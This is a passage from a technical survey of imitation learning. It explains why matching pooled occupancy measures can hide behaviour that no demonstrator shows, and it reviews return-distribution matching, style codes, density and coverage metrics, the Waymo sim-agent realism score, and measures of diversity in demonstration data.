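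A robot has to get past two posts in a row and can pass each on the left or the right. Whichever side it takes at the first post, it returns to the same spot before the second, so its state there doesn't show how it passed the first. Expert A passes both posts on the left and expert B passes both on the right. Each supplies half the recordings. The agent has no memory and picks a side at random at each post.

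| Run | Experts, pooled | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Left, right | 0 | 1/4 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1/4 |
| Right, right | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each of the four state-action pairs (left or right, at the first or second post) makes up a quarter of the experts' steps and a quarter of the agent's. The two occupancy measures are identical, so every distance between them is 0. But half of the agent's runs weave between the posts, which neither expert does. The total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is

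$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac12 .$$

With ten posts, the occupancy measures would still match, but only 2 in 1,024 of the agent's runs would stay on one side throughout, and the distance between trajectories would be 0.998.

The driver who tossed one coin for two junctions produced the same statistics, but needed a memory to do so. Here each expert follows a simple, consistent policy, and the problem comes entirely from pooling their demonstrations. The earlier bounds on return still hold, so the agent earns the pool's average return under any reward that is a sum over individual recorded steps. The bounds don't rule out harm if weaving itself is dangerous, because no single step shows that the robot is weaving.

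In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) used demonstrations from a driving simulator in which human drivers passed another car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. An agent trained on them with GAIL passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left. They attribute this to the classifier, which scores one state-action pair at a time, so the agent never has to match a whole run. The same can happen with any method that matches only occupancy measures.

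### A memoryless policy can match any pool

The example is a case of a general result. Let $d(s,a)$ be the pooled occupancy measure and $d(s)$ its total over actions. The memoryless policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)}$$

has the same occupancy measure as the pool, however many experts contributed to it.

Derman and Strauch (1966) gave a short proof in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* for policies that may also depend on the time step. The agent starts in the same states as the experts and picks each action as often as they did from that state at that time. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so it has the same distribution for the agent as for the experts. The same argument applies at every later step.

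For discounted occupancy measures, the policy doesn't need to know the time. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) wanted to replace a mixture of policies, one of which the agent draws at the start of each episode, with a single policy that earns the same average return. A pool of experts is such a mixture. Syed and colleagues used the fact that visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These equations are linear, so if each expert's visits satisfy them, the average over experts does too.

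In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman extended the result to experts with any kind of memory and to continuous states and actions. They believed nobody had formally proved even the finite, discounted case, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits a proof to Borkar (1988). The result always holds with a discount factor below 1, but without discounting it can fail if the expected number of visits is infinite.

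Memory can cause the same problem with only one demonstrator. Laroche and colleagues consider an expert that repeats an action a fixed number of times and then ends the episode. If someone always knocks three times before opening a door, the memoryless policy that matches their statistics without discounting knocks with probability 3/4 at each step. It averages three knocks per episode, but it knocks exactly three times in only 11% of episodes and never knocks in 25%.

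They also prove that the memoryless match gives some probability to every finite run the expert could produce. Its error is therefore extra behaviour, which an evaluator will miss by checking only whether the agent can do everything the experts did.

### What the returns reveal

In the post example, a reward of 1 for each left and 0 for each right gives the experts a return of 2 or 0, equally often. The agent gets 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean is 1 for both, but the variance is 1 for the experts and 1/2 for the agent. How much the spread reveals depends on the reward:

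| Reward | Mean, both | Variance, experts | Variance, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each left | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 for left at the first post, 1 for right at the second | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 for left at the first post only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under the last reward, the experts and the agent have the same distribution of returns, even though half the agent's runs are still wrong.

Lazzati and Metelli make matching the whole distribution of returns the goal of imitation, because they want agents to take the same risks as the expert. If $\eta_r^\pi$ is the distribution of returns that policy $\pi$ earns under reward $r$, their aim is

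$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_\pi W\big(\eta_r^\pi,\eta_r^{\pi_E}\big),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Under the reward for lefts, the distance in the post example is 0.5, since half the agent's probability sits at 1 and has to move to 0 or 2. A small distance also limits the gap in variance, to at most $4H$ times the distance when an episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

Memoryless policies can't always achieve this goal. In one of the paper's examples, the agent first gets a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the expert then chooses whatever brings the total to 1. A memoryless agent doesn't know which reward it got, so whatever it does, its total is 0 or 2 half the time, and the distance between its distribution of totals and the expert's is 0.5.

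Letting the policy depend on the reward collected so far solves this problem. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy of this kind can always reproduce the expert's distribution of returns. With the reward for lefts, a robot at the second post has collected 1 if it went left at the first and 0 if it went right, so the running total records its first choice. In other tasks the number of possible totals can grow exponentially, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of $\theta$, which adds at most $H\theta$ to the distance.

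They give two algorithms for tasks with a known reward and finite numbers of states, $S$, and actions, $A$:

- **RS-BC** counts how often the expert took each action, given the state, the time and the running total. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs at most on the order of $SAH^6/\epsilon^3$ demonstrations to get within $\epsilon$ of the expert's distribution.
- **RS-KT** also needs an exact model of the environment. It estimates the expert's distribution of returns and searches for the policy that comes closest to it. It needs only on the order of $H^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, however many states there are, because each return is a single number.

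They tested both in 50 small random environments with two states, two actions and five steps. The experts had memory. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between returns, which could range from 0 to 5:

| Demonstrations | 20 | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Memoryless cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |

Cloning stopped improving because no memoryless policy could get much closer. With memoryless experts, cloning did slightly better than both new algorithms. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's error was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, about the same as cloning's. A direct estimate of the expert's returns was within 0.008, which suggests that RS-KT would do far better, although it wasn't tested at that size. The tasks are artificial and use no human data, so the results support the theory but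 don't show how much it matters for real demonstrators.

When the reward is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli aim to match the expert's returns under every possible reward. In principle, a manageable number of demonstrations is enough, but Lazzati and Metelli have no practical algorithm for finding the policy. Evaluation is easier because the agent already exists. The evaluator only needs to choose several plausible rewards, sort the agent's and the expert's returns under each, and compare the two sorted lists.

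### Comparing longer stretches of behaviour

The most direct remedy is to compare several steps at a time. In the post example, a window covering both choices shows that the experts never go left and then right. If 50 steps separate the posts, comparing consecutive pairs of steps misses this pattern. But long windows are hard to compare from limited recordings, since ten steps of Walker2d contain 230 numbers.

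Matching whole trajectories can take an impractical amount of data. Lazzati and Metelli construct a task with $S$ states and $H$ steps in which any algorithm given $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ demonstrations still differs from the expert's trajectory distribution by an average total variation of at least 0.18. With 11 states and seven steps, the number of demonstrations is 999,999.

A simpler option is to reduce each run to a category. In *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors*, Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues (2025) recorded which doors each run passed through in a maze, then compared how often the agent and the demonstrators took each route. Their score is the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies, which is twice the total variation distance and so ranges from 0 to 2. In one maze dataset, which closely resembles the post example, half the runs go left, half go right,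 and the paths meet in the middle. Another dataset has 12 routes.

| Method | Success, 2 routes | Distance, 2 routes | Success, 12 routes | Distance, 12 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 60% | 1.40 | 100% | 1.74 |
| BESO | 100% | 0.14 | 99.8% | 0.74 |
| DDPM-GPT | 100% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.60 |
| ZBC | 100% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.26 |

BESO and DDPM-GPT are cloning methods that use diffusion models to represent several possible actions in the same state. ZBC also gives the policy the style to follow as an input. On the 12-route maze, all four methods succeed almost every time, so success rates can't show how differently they behave.

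The contrast is even sharper on a task where a robot arm avoids obstacles. The demonstrators used 24 routes equally often. Plain cloning succeeded every time but had a distance of 1.917, the distance for an agent that takes the same route on every run.

Small differences in distance are less informative, because even a perfect copy of the two-route mixture would have an average distance of about 0.08 over 100 runs by chance. Distances of 0.04 and 0.10 are therefore too close to rank. The evaluator also has to define the routes, and the score doesn't measure differences within a route, such as speed.

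### Giving the agent a memory or a style

An agent that remembers its first choice can match the two experts perfectly by picking a side at random at the first post and repeating it at the second. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved more generally that, with finite numbers of states and decisions, drawing one rule at the start and keeping to it produces the same behaviour as some single rule. For an imitator, a pool of consistent experts is therefore equivalent to one expert with a memory. This may partly explain why memory helped much more with six people's recordings than with one person's in Mandlekar and colleagues' nut-fitting task.

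Memory has drawbacks. Petitbois and colleagues note that transformers take longer to run as the history grows, while recurrent networks may forget its earlier parts. Memory also doesn't let a user choose which style the agent follows. The evaluation has to change as well, because the pooled occupancy distance is 0 with or without memory.

InfoGAIL instead gives the policy a code $c$, which stays fixed for the whole episode. The policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,c)$. To stop it ignoring the code, training adds a reward for behaviour from which a second network, $Q$, can guess the code:

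$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c).$$

Here $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, and $L$ can't exceed the mutual information between the code and the trajectory $\tau$. In the passing task, Li and colleagues used 80 human trajectories and two codes, with no labels for the side. One code came to represent passing on the left and the other on the right. The second network sorted 81.9% of the human state-action pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance and 90.8% for a convolutional network. That accuracy shows that the codes correspond to real styles, but it doesn't measure how closely the agent's left-hand passes resemble the human ones.

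InfoGAIL needs the number of styles and their frequencies in advance. To save computation, Li and colleagues also had the second network predict the code from single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. The classifier, as in GAIL, evaluates single pairs too, so neither network checks whether a whole run resembles an expert's. On the post task, the first code could come to mean "left, then right" and the second "right, then left". Every pair would reveal its code and the pooled occupancy would match perfectly, so this agent would do as well on InfoGAIL's objective as one that copied the experts, even though it would weave on every run. The risk is smaller in driving, where the car's position usually shows which side it chose.

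Petitbois and colleagues avoid choosing the number of styles with ZBC, which learns a separate style code for every recorded trajectory. The agent draws one of these codes at random for each run. A policy tied this closely to individual recordings can be fragile. When the starting position in the 12-route maze varied slightly, ZBC's success rate fell from 100% to 45%. A variant that shares training data between similar trajectories fell to 68%. On a box-pushing task, ZBC came closer than BESO to the demonstrators' mix of methods (0.17 against 0.47) but succeeded only 55% of the time, compared with 91% for BESO.

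Another approach trains several sub-policies and a router that chooses between them. *LAR-MoE* (2026) points out that the sub-policies the router picks early get more training, so the router picks them even more often and leaves others underused. To prevent this, it trains the router first.

### Scoring each demonstrator separately

If the evaluator knows who made each recording, they can run the agent in each person's style and compare those runs with that person's held-out demonstrations. The table shows this comparison for three agents on the post task, measured by total variation. The agent without a code is compared with each expert in turn.

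| Agent | Pooled occupancy | Each expert's own occupancy | Pooled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random side at each post | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Codes for "left, right" and "right, left" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Codes for "left, left" and "right, right" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate scores for each expert are enough to identify both faulty agents, without comparing whole trajectories. This works here because neither expert's next move depends on its earlier moves. The original problem would return with a person who sometimes goes left twice and sometimes right twice, and Li and colleagues point out that one person may well switch strategies.

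Separate scoring also needs more recordings per person, and each noise floor comes from a smaller sample. Pooling doesn't avoid this problem, because random splits of a pool can contain different mixtures of people. With ten runs from each expert at the posts, two random halves of the pool differ by 0.17 in total variation on average, only because one half usually has more of expert A's runs. Putting five runs from each expert in each half lowers the floor to 0. An evaluator who doesn't balance the halves this way could mistake an agent with the wrong mixture for a perfect copy.

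When styles are inferred, a held-out trajectory's style code must be inferred too. A code inferred from the whole trajectory may contain information about the behaviour the agent is supposed to predict, so it is safer to infer the style from one recording and test the agent on another by the same person.

### When one reward fits nobody

Pooling can be just as misleading when the goal is to recover a reward. Suppose expert A now goes left 90% of the time and B goes right 90% of the time, each out of preference. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$, A's choices imply that left is worth $\ln 9\approx2.2$ more than right, and B's imply that it is worth 2.2 less. The pooled choices are split evenly, so the inferred gap is 0. Training an agent on that reward gives it no incentive to go the way either expert prefers.

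A compromise reward can also represent a goal that none of the demonstrators has. If one person likes to walk at 1 metre per second and another at 3, a reward that penalises the squared distance from a target speed will fit best with a target of 2, which neither of them uses. A more flexible reward with peaks at 1 and 3 would fit the pooled behaviour better, but it would still describe someone who is equally happy at either speed, when each person prefers one.

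More data doesn't help, because the method that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse still selects the best-fitting reward, and every candidate reward leads to a memoryless policy. For the original pair of experts, who never change sides, the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence a memoryless policy can achieve is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which it reaches by picking a side at random at each post.

Different behaviour doesn't always mean different aims, though. If A and B choose sides out of habit, like the default-taker earlier, a gap of 0 is correct. The evaluator could find out by asking them what they were trying to do.

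Demonstrators may share an aim but reach it in different ways, and the usual methods encode only a single behaviour. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) addresses this by building one reward as the sum of a series of classifiers. On simulated tasks, policies trained on this reward were as good as those from cloning methods designed for varied demonstrations.

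When demonstrators have different aims, the alternative is to infer several rewards. The review *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this approach, called multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning, as clustering the trajectories and estimating a reward for each cluster. The number of clusters is hard to choose because too few will merge people with different aims, and too many will leave little data for each reward. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number from the demonstrations, and its experiments show that underestimating or overestimating it affects the results.

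Synthetic experts are useful for testing such methods because the researcher can give two of them opposite rewards and pool their recordings. The researcher should then compare each inferred reward with the reward of the expert whose runs it is meant to explain. Comparing it with the average of the two experts' rewards would give a perfect score to an inferred gap of 0, which fits neither expert.

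## Measuring fidelity and variety separately

An agent trained on several people's demonstrations can leave out one of their styles, or it can do something that none of them does. A single distance can give both mistakes the same score. Suppose the experts spend half their time at position 0 and half at position 10. An agent that always stays at 0 copies one style perfectly and leaves out the other. Its Wasserstein distance from the experts is 5, because half of its probability has to move 10 units. An agent that always stays at 5 is never where any expert goes, but its distance is also 5, because all of its probability has to move 5 units.

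The most widely used score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance, also reduces the comparison to one number. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, object that this number doesn't separate fidelity (how closely the generated images resemble real ones) from diversity (how much of the real images' variety they include). They propose density to measure fidelity and coverage to measure diversity, and both work on recorded states as well as on images.

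### Density and coverage

Both scores start with a ball around each expert state. The ball reaches as far as that state's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other expert states, so balls are small where the expert spends a lot of time and large where it rarely goes. With $N$ expert states, $M$ agent states $y_j$, and $B_i$ for the ball around expert state $i$, the scores are

$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{y_j\in B_i\},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{some } y_j\in B_i\}.$$

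Density is the average number of balls that an agent state falls into, divided by $k$. It measures how typical the agent's states are of the expert's. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one agent state, so it measures how much of the expert's range the agent reaches.

If the agent's and expert's states are independent samples from the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1. For large samples of equal size, the expected coverage approaches $1-1/2^k$, which is about 0.97 when $k=5$. Neither value depends on the number of features, unlike the noise floor of a Wasserstein distance.

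In the table, 1,000 expert states form two tight clusters around 0 and 10, each agent also supplies 1,000 states, and $k$ is 5:

| Agent | Wasserstein distance | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half near 0, half near 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Always near 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always near 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% near 0, 10% near 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |

The two agents at distance 5 now look very different. One weakness of coverage is that it depends on how many states the evaluator records. If the evaluator recorded 10,000 of the last agent's states instead of 1,000, coverage would rise to almost 1, because even a neglected style would get enough visits to reach nearly every ball. The agent would still neglect that style just as much. Using equal numbers of agent and expert states reduces this problem.

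Density replaced an earlier score called precision, the share of agent states that fall into at least one ball. A single unusual expert state, such as a stumble in one demonstration, has a very large ball, and precision gives full credit to every agent state inside it. Density gives an agent state only $1/k$ credit if it lies in that ball and no other. In an example by Naeem and colleagues, using density instead of precision lowers the score from 100% to 60%.

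A higher density isn't always better, since an agent that keeps to the expert's most common states can score above 1. High scores on some points can also hide failures on others. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example with $k=2$ and three generated points. Two of the points fall into three balls each and score 1.5, while the third is far from everything and scores 0, so the average is 1. Capping each point's score at 1 lowers the average to 0.67, which reflects the bad point. The paper's version of coverage counts how many generated points fall into each ball, up to $k$, so a ball with only one point no longer counts as fully covered. Both scores are also calibrated so that 0.8 means a sample is as good as one with 80% good points and 20% bad ones.

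Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested the existing fidelity and diversity scores with simple checks, and every score failed many of them. Salvy and colleagues designed their own scores in response and report that these do well on the same checks. Density and coverage are therefore better for diagnosing what kind of mistake an agent makes than for ranking agents with close scores.

The choice of features matters as much here as it does for the Wasserstein distance. When Naeem and colleagues scored the same set of good-quality generated digits twice, density was 0.047 with features from a network trained on photographs and 0.491 with features from an untrained network. Both scores also usually pool single states, so a memoryless agent that weaves between the two posts would score perfectly on both unless each point represents a longer stretch of behaviour.

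### Six measures of the same kitchen robot

*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) uses density and coverage alongside four other measures. Its agents control a robot arm in a simulated kitchen with seven tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. People recorded 566 demonstrations in virtual reality, each with four tasks in a set order. The demonstrations include 25 different orders, each appearing about equally often.

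All the agents learn by behavioural cloning but choose actions differently. The simplest predicts an average action. Plain Diffusion BC starts from random noise and removes it over 50 steps to produce an action. Diffusion-X adds eight steps that push the action towards more likely ones. Diffusion-KDE draws 100 candidate actions and takes the one where the candidates are most densely clustered.

Pearce and colleagues trained each agent three times, ran it 100 times after each training run, and measured:

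- **Four tasks:** the share of runs in which the agent completed at least four tasks.
- **Task order:** the Wasserstein distance between how often the agent and the people completed each sequence of tasks.
- **Timing:** the Wasserstein distance between the times they took to complete one, two, three and four tasks, averaged over the four.
- **State distance:** the Wasserstein distance between all the states the agent visited and all the states in the human recordings. Each state is a list of 30 numbers.
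- **Density and coverage**, with $k=10$.

These are the results for the agents built on transformers, the largest of the three network designs:

| Agent | Four tasks | Task order | Timing | State distance | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average action | 0.69 | 1.47 | 5.85 | 0.397 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion BC | 0.77 | 1.35 | 4.11 | 0.340 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Diffusion-X | 0.88 | 1.17 | 4.65 | 0.365 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
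| Diffusion-KDE | 0.89 | 1.31 | 5.28 | 0.418 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| People | 0.98 | – | – | 0.223 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Of the four agents, Diffusion-KDE completes four tasks most often but has the largest state distance from the people. The agent that predicts an average action finishes 20 percentage points less often than Diffusion-KDE, yet is closer to the people. Plain Diffusion BC also finishes less often than Diffusion-KDE and is the closest. Diffusion-KDE's distance exceeds the human noise floor of 0.223 by 0.195, and Diffusion BC's exceeds it by 0.117.

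The density scores suggest why. Diffusion-KDE always takes a popular action, so it stays in typical states, where it is less likely to make a mistake but also shows less of the variety in the recordings. Pearce and colleagues conclude that it overfits to a smaller number of task orders, but the evidence for that is mixed. With transformers, Diffusion-KDE's task-order distance is no worse than plain Diffusion BC's, and their coverage differs by only 0.01, about the size of the standard error. With a smaller network, Diffusion-KDE is further from the human task orders, at 1.60 (standard error 0.24) against 1.31. Diffusion-KDE may be losing variety mainly in how the arm moves, rather than in which tasks it chooses.

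No agent is best on every measure. A developer who mainly wants the tasks done could pick Diffusion-X, which finishes almost as often as Diffusion-KDE and is closer to human behaviour on every distance measure. If the aim is to reproduce human behaviour, the choice is between Diffusion BC, which matches states and timing more closely, and Diffusion-X, which matches task order more closely.

The timing distance leaves out failures, so an agent that rarely finishes can still do well on it. One agent, which divides each joint's movement into 20 fixed values, completed four tasks in only 34% of runs but scored 6.13 on timing, close to the 5.85 of an agent that finished twice as often. Failures do affect the task-order measure, so it mixes variety with competence. The worst score, 5.25, went to an agent that never completed four tasks.

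The human row is an imperfect noise floor. Pearce and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen human trajectories with the full set of 566, which included those 100. New recordings from the same people would probably have given a distance above 0.223. For large, independent samples of equal size from the same people, the formula gives coverage close to 1. The human coverage was only 0.56, but the samples were unequal, and the ten states nearest to a recorded state are often neighbouring steps of the same trajectory. If that trajectory isn't among the 100, the ball may stay empty. An agent's coverage of 0.45 is therefore about 80% of the coverage of 100 human runs.

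Simple counts can also reveal a change in variety. Image generators often use a setting called guidance, which makes images more typical but less diverse. When Pearce and colleagues applied strong guidance to the kitchen agent, the agent favoured unusual choices instead. People started with the bottom burner in 10% of demonstrations. The agent did so in 7% of runs without guidance and 25% with it, while its rate of completing four tasks fell from 63% to 8%.

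### Matching single actions but not sequences

The same researchers cloned a skilled player of the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* from 45,000 recorded steps, or about 47 minutes of play. The player stands on a platform and shoots at approaching enemies. Here they measured the Wasserstein distance between actions, meaning mouse movements and clicks. They did this for single steps, then for windows of 16 and 32 steps, which last one and two seconds. The agents below use the larger of two image networks:

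| Agent | Game score | Single steps | One second | Two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average action | 17.8 | 5.5 | 28.1 | 48.9 |
| K-means+Residual | 16.8 | 3.8 | 29.2 | 51.8 |
| Diffusion BC | 19.0 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 50.4 |
| Diffusion-X | 24.0 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 44.4 |
| Human | 36.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

K-means+Residual picks one of 64 typical actions and then adjusts it. It comes closest to the player over single steps, but Diffusion-X is closest over one and two seconds. Over those longer spans, even the agent that predicts an average action does better than K-means+Residual. Apparently K-means+Residual makes each mouse movement about as often as the player does but doesn't combine the movements into the same sequences. An evaluator who measured only single steps would pick the wrong agent for copying how the player aims.

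Only distances in the same column are comparable, because longer windows put more numbers into each point. The distance between two separate samples would normally grow with the window, but in the human row it falls from 0.73 to 0.38. One possible reason is that the two human samples overlapped, in which case the distances in that row are lower than the true noise floor.

### How the Waymo challenge scores simulated traffic

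Developers test self-driving cars among simulated road users, which should behave as real ones do. Collision rates can't measure this, because an agent that never moves can have a collision rate of zero. In 2023 the self-driving company Waymo started a public competition that scores simulated traffic by distribution instead, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe. The scoring works like this:

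1. The agent receives a recorded scene, with a map, the traffic signals and 1.1 seconds of movement.
2. It simulates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, in steps of a tenth of a second. It does this 32 times.
3. The scorer uses the 32 runs to build histograms of nine quantities for the simulated road users.
4. It looks up how much probability each histogram gives to what the real road user did next.
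5. It combines the results into one score between 0 and 1.

Four of the quantities describe movement: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe interaction, namely the distance to the nearest object, the time to collision and whether a collision happens. The other two are the distance to the road edge and whether the road user leaves the road. Collisions and road departures get twice the weight of the others, to promote safety.

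For a quantity such as speed, the score over $T$ steps is

$$m=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t)\Big),$$

where $x_t$ is the recorded value at step $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the histogram gives it. The histogram pools all the steps, so an agent doesn't lose points for braking a second later than the real driver.

Pooling also means a perfect copy doesn't score 1. Suppose a real car spends half of the 8 seconds in one speed band and half in another. Replaying the recording exactly gives each band a probability of 0.5, so the speed score is 0.5. Montali and colleagues submitted the real recordings and got 0.561 on speed and 0.722 overall, which they treat as a practical upper limit. An agent that moved at random scored 0.155. Like other pooled measures, the speed score ignores the order of events.

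Scores from different years aren't comparable. The winning entry in 2023 scored 0.5168, according to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), but the same agent scores 0.645 in Montali and colleagues' later table. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* explains that a new version of the scoring computes collisions and road departures more accurately. Waymo's *Sim Agents* notes that the 2025 version added traffic-light violations and a new filter for time to collision.

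On a third-party tracker, Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, the highest score under the 2025 rules is 0.786, for an agent called SMART-R1. The limit of 0.722 for a perfect replay applies to the older rules, so this score doesn't show that SMART-R1 beat a perfect replay. The tracker's ten highest entries are within 0.004 of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which agent is more realistic. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, though its *Challenges* says the leaderboards remain open.

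Agents can rank differently on realism and competence in traffic, as they did in the kitchen. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART-tiny, which learned from 52 days of human driving, with agents that learned through self-play, driving among copies of themselves. SMART-tiny had the highest realism score, at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for regularised self-play and 0.68 for self-play alone, but it collided more often and completed its task less often.

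### What the traffic score misses

The nine quantities have separate histograms. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which uses the Waymo score to measure human likeness, points out that the score isn't a single likelihood for whole trajectories. If people drive fast on open roads and slowly near other cars, an agent could match their mix of speeds and their mix of distances but combine them wrongly.

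The separate histograms may also make it easier for simple programs to score well. SUMO, a traffic simulator that relies on hand-built models of driving, scored 0.653 under the 2024 rules, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

The realism score usually rewards variety. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different futures from one motion-prediction model scored 11% better than 32 copies of its most likely future. If the real driver does something less likely, 32 identical runs give that behaviour almost no probability. Scoring by distance from the recorded path instead penalises an agent for exploring other reasonable futures. The 2023 winner's runs averaged 3.86 metres from the recorded path, compared with 2.13 metres for MTR+++, which scored lower on realism.

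Several teams designed their agents to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues worry that this leaves out rare parts of real driving, such as distracted drivers and close calls. They suggest that the recordings may contain too few collisions, or that the score may be limited.

The way the score is calculated gives some support to the second explanation. Within a scene, the score averages logarithms over time, but across scenes it averages the likelihoods. Suppose every scene has one car, and 5% of the real cars collide without any warning in the first second. An agent that also collides in 5% of its runs gets 0.95 in most scenes and 0.05 in the rest, which averages 0.905. An agent that never collides is less realistic but scores higher, because it gets 1 in most scenes and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.95. Averaging logarithms across scenes would reverse this result, because it would heavily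 penalise an agent for giving no probability to something that happened.

Some entries removed collisions by discarding the simulated runs in which they occurred. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions that the self-driving car caused, making the car look safer than it is. A developer testing a car in simulated traffic would therefore want to know both an agent's collision score and how the agent achieved it.

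### Variety in the demonstrations themselves

Several papers from 2026 measure variety in a set of demonstrations before anyone trains an agent on them. These measures say nothing about fidelity. An example is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct trajectories a set contains. It starts with a table $K$ of similarities between all pairs of $m$ trajectories, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and computes

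$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/m$. Ten identical trajectories score 1, and ten unrelated ones score 10. Five copies each of two unrelated trajectories score 2, while nine copies of one and one of the other score 1.38. If the experts divide their time between 0 and 10, their score is about 2. An agent that divides its time between 100 and 110 would get the same score without ever doing what an expert does.

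*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of this score, which is an entropy, and measures similarity with the signature kernel. The kernel compares the shapes of whole paths, including the order of events, and ignores how fast the robot moves along them. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this entropy had a correlation of 0.74 to 1.00 with the trained policy's success rate.

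Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because the sets of demonstrations differed in size, and larger sets tend to have higher entropy and produce better policies. Sirigiri and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing sets of the same size, chosen either at random or to maximise entropy. Choosing for entropy consistently helped on the drink-can task. On a nut-fitting task it made little difference with few demonstrations, and on a harder two-armed task it was no better than random choice, or slightly worse, until the sets grew. On three of four real-robot tasks, training on a chosen subset worked better than training on the full dataset, which suggests that some of the extra demonstrations were redundant or harmful.

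Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, tested more directly whether variety can be harmful. Their measure covers only the parts of a demonstration where the arm moves through free space. It lines up those paths by their target and scales them to the same length, so that moving the target doesn't count as variety. The score is

$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln\sum_j\lambda_j,$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the independent ways in which the paths differ in shape, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of those ways. The first term rises with the number of ways, and the second with the size of the differences.

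In one study, demonstrations showed a simulated arm passing through a point on a circle above its target, and the circle was widened to add variety. For a policy trained from scratch, success first rose with variety and then fell. Too little variety left the policy without examples to follow when it strayed from the usual path, while too much gave it several conflicting ways to approach the same target, which it could end up mixing. The best amount of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a large model already trained on other robot data, success fell almost steadily as variety increased. On a real arm, stacking cubes worked best with moderate variety, while two easier tasks worked best with the least.

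Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoDemo* that the same model could benefit from variety. They trained a program by reinforcement learning to solve each task in several ways, then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 3,000 of its successful runs. Average success over four simulated tasks was 62%, compared with 40% for the best of the other data sources. Average success was highest when they pushed the program moderately towards variety and dropped when they pushed it harder, which agrees with Luo and colleagues.

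The two papers may differ on $\pi_{0.5}$ because they varied different things. Luo and colleagues added detours to one way of doing the task, while Park and colleagues looked for new ways that still worked, which probably gave the policy useful examples over more of the task. Park and colleagues also computed the Vendi score both over the whole dataset, which they call coverage (not the score defined earlier), and over repeated solutions to one starting scene. On the task average, the whole-dataset score had a rank correlation of 0.50 with success, against 0.39 for the single scene. They describe these correlations as noisy because there were only seven data sources. Variety alone didn't decide the outcome. On the cube-stacking task, a rival source scored higher on both versions but produced a less successful policy, at 42% against 57%.

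All three papers evaluate variety by whether the trained policy completes the task. Removing a style that some demonstrators prefer could raise that success rate, so a developer who wants an agent to reproduce every style shouldn't use these results to decide which demonstrations to discard.

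## Demonstrators with different skill: matching them or doing better

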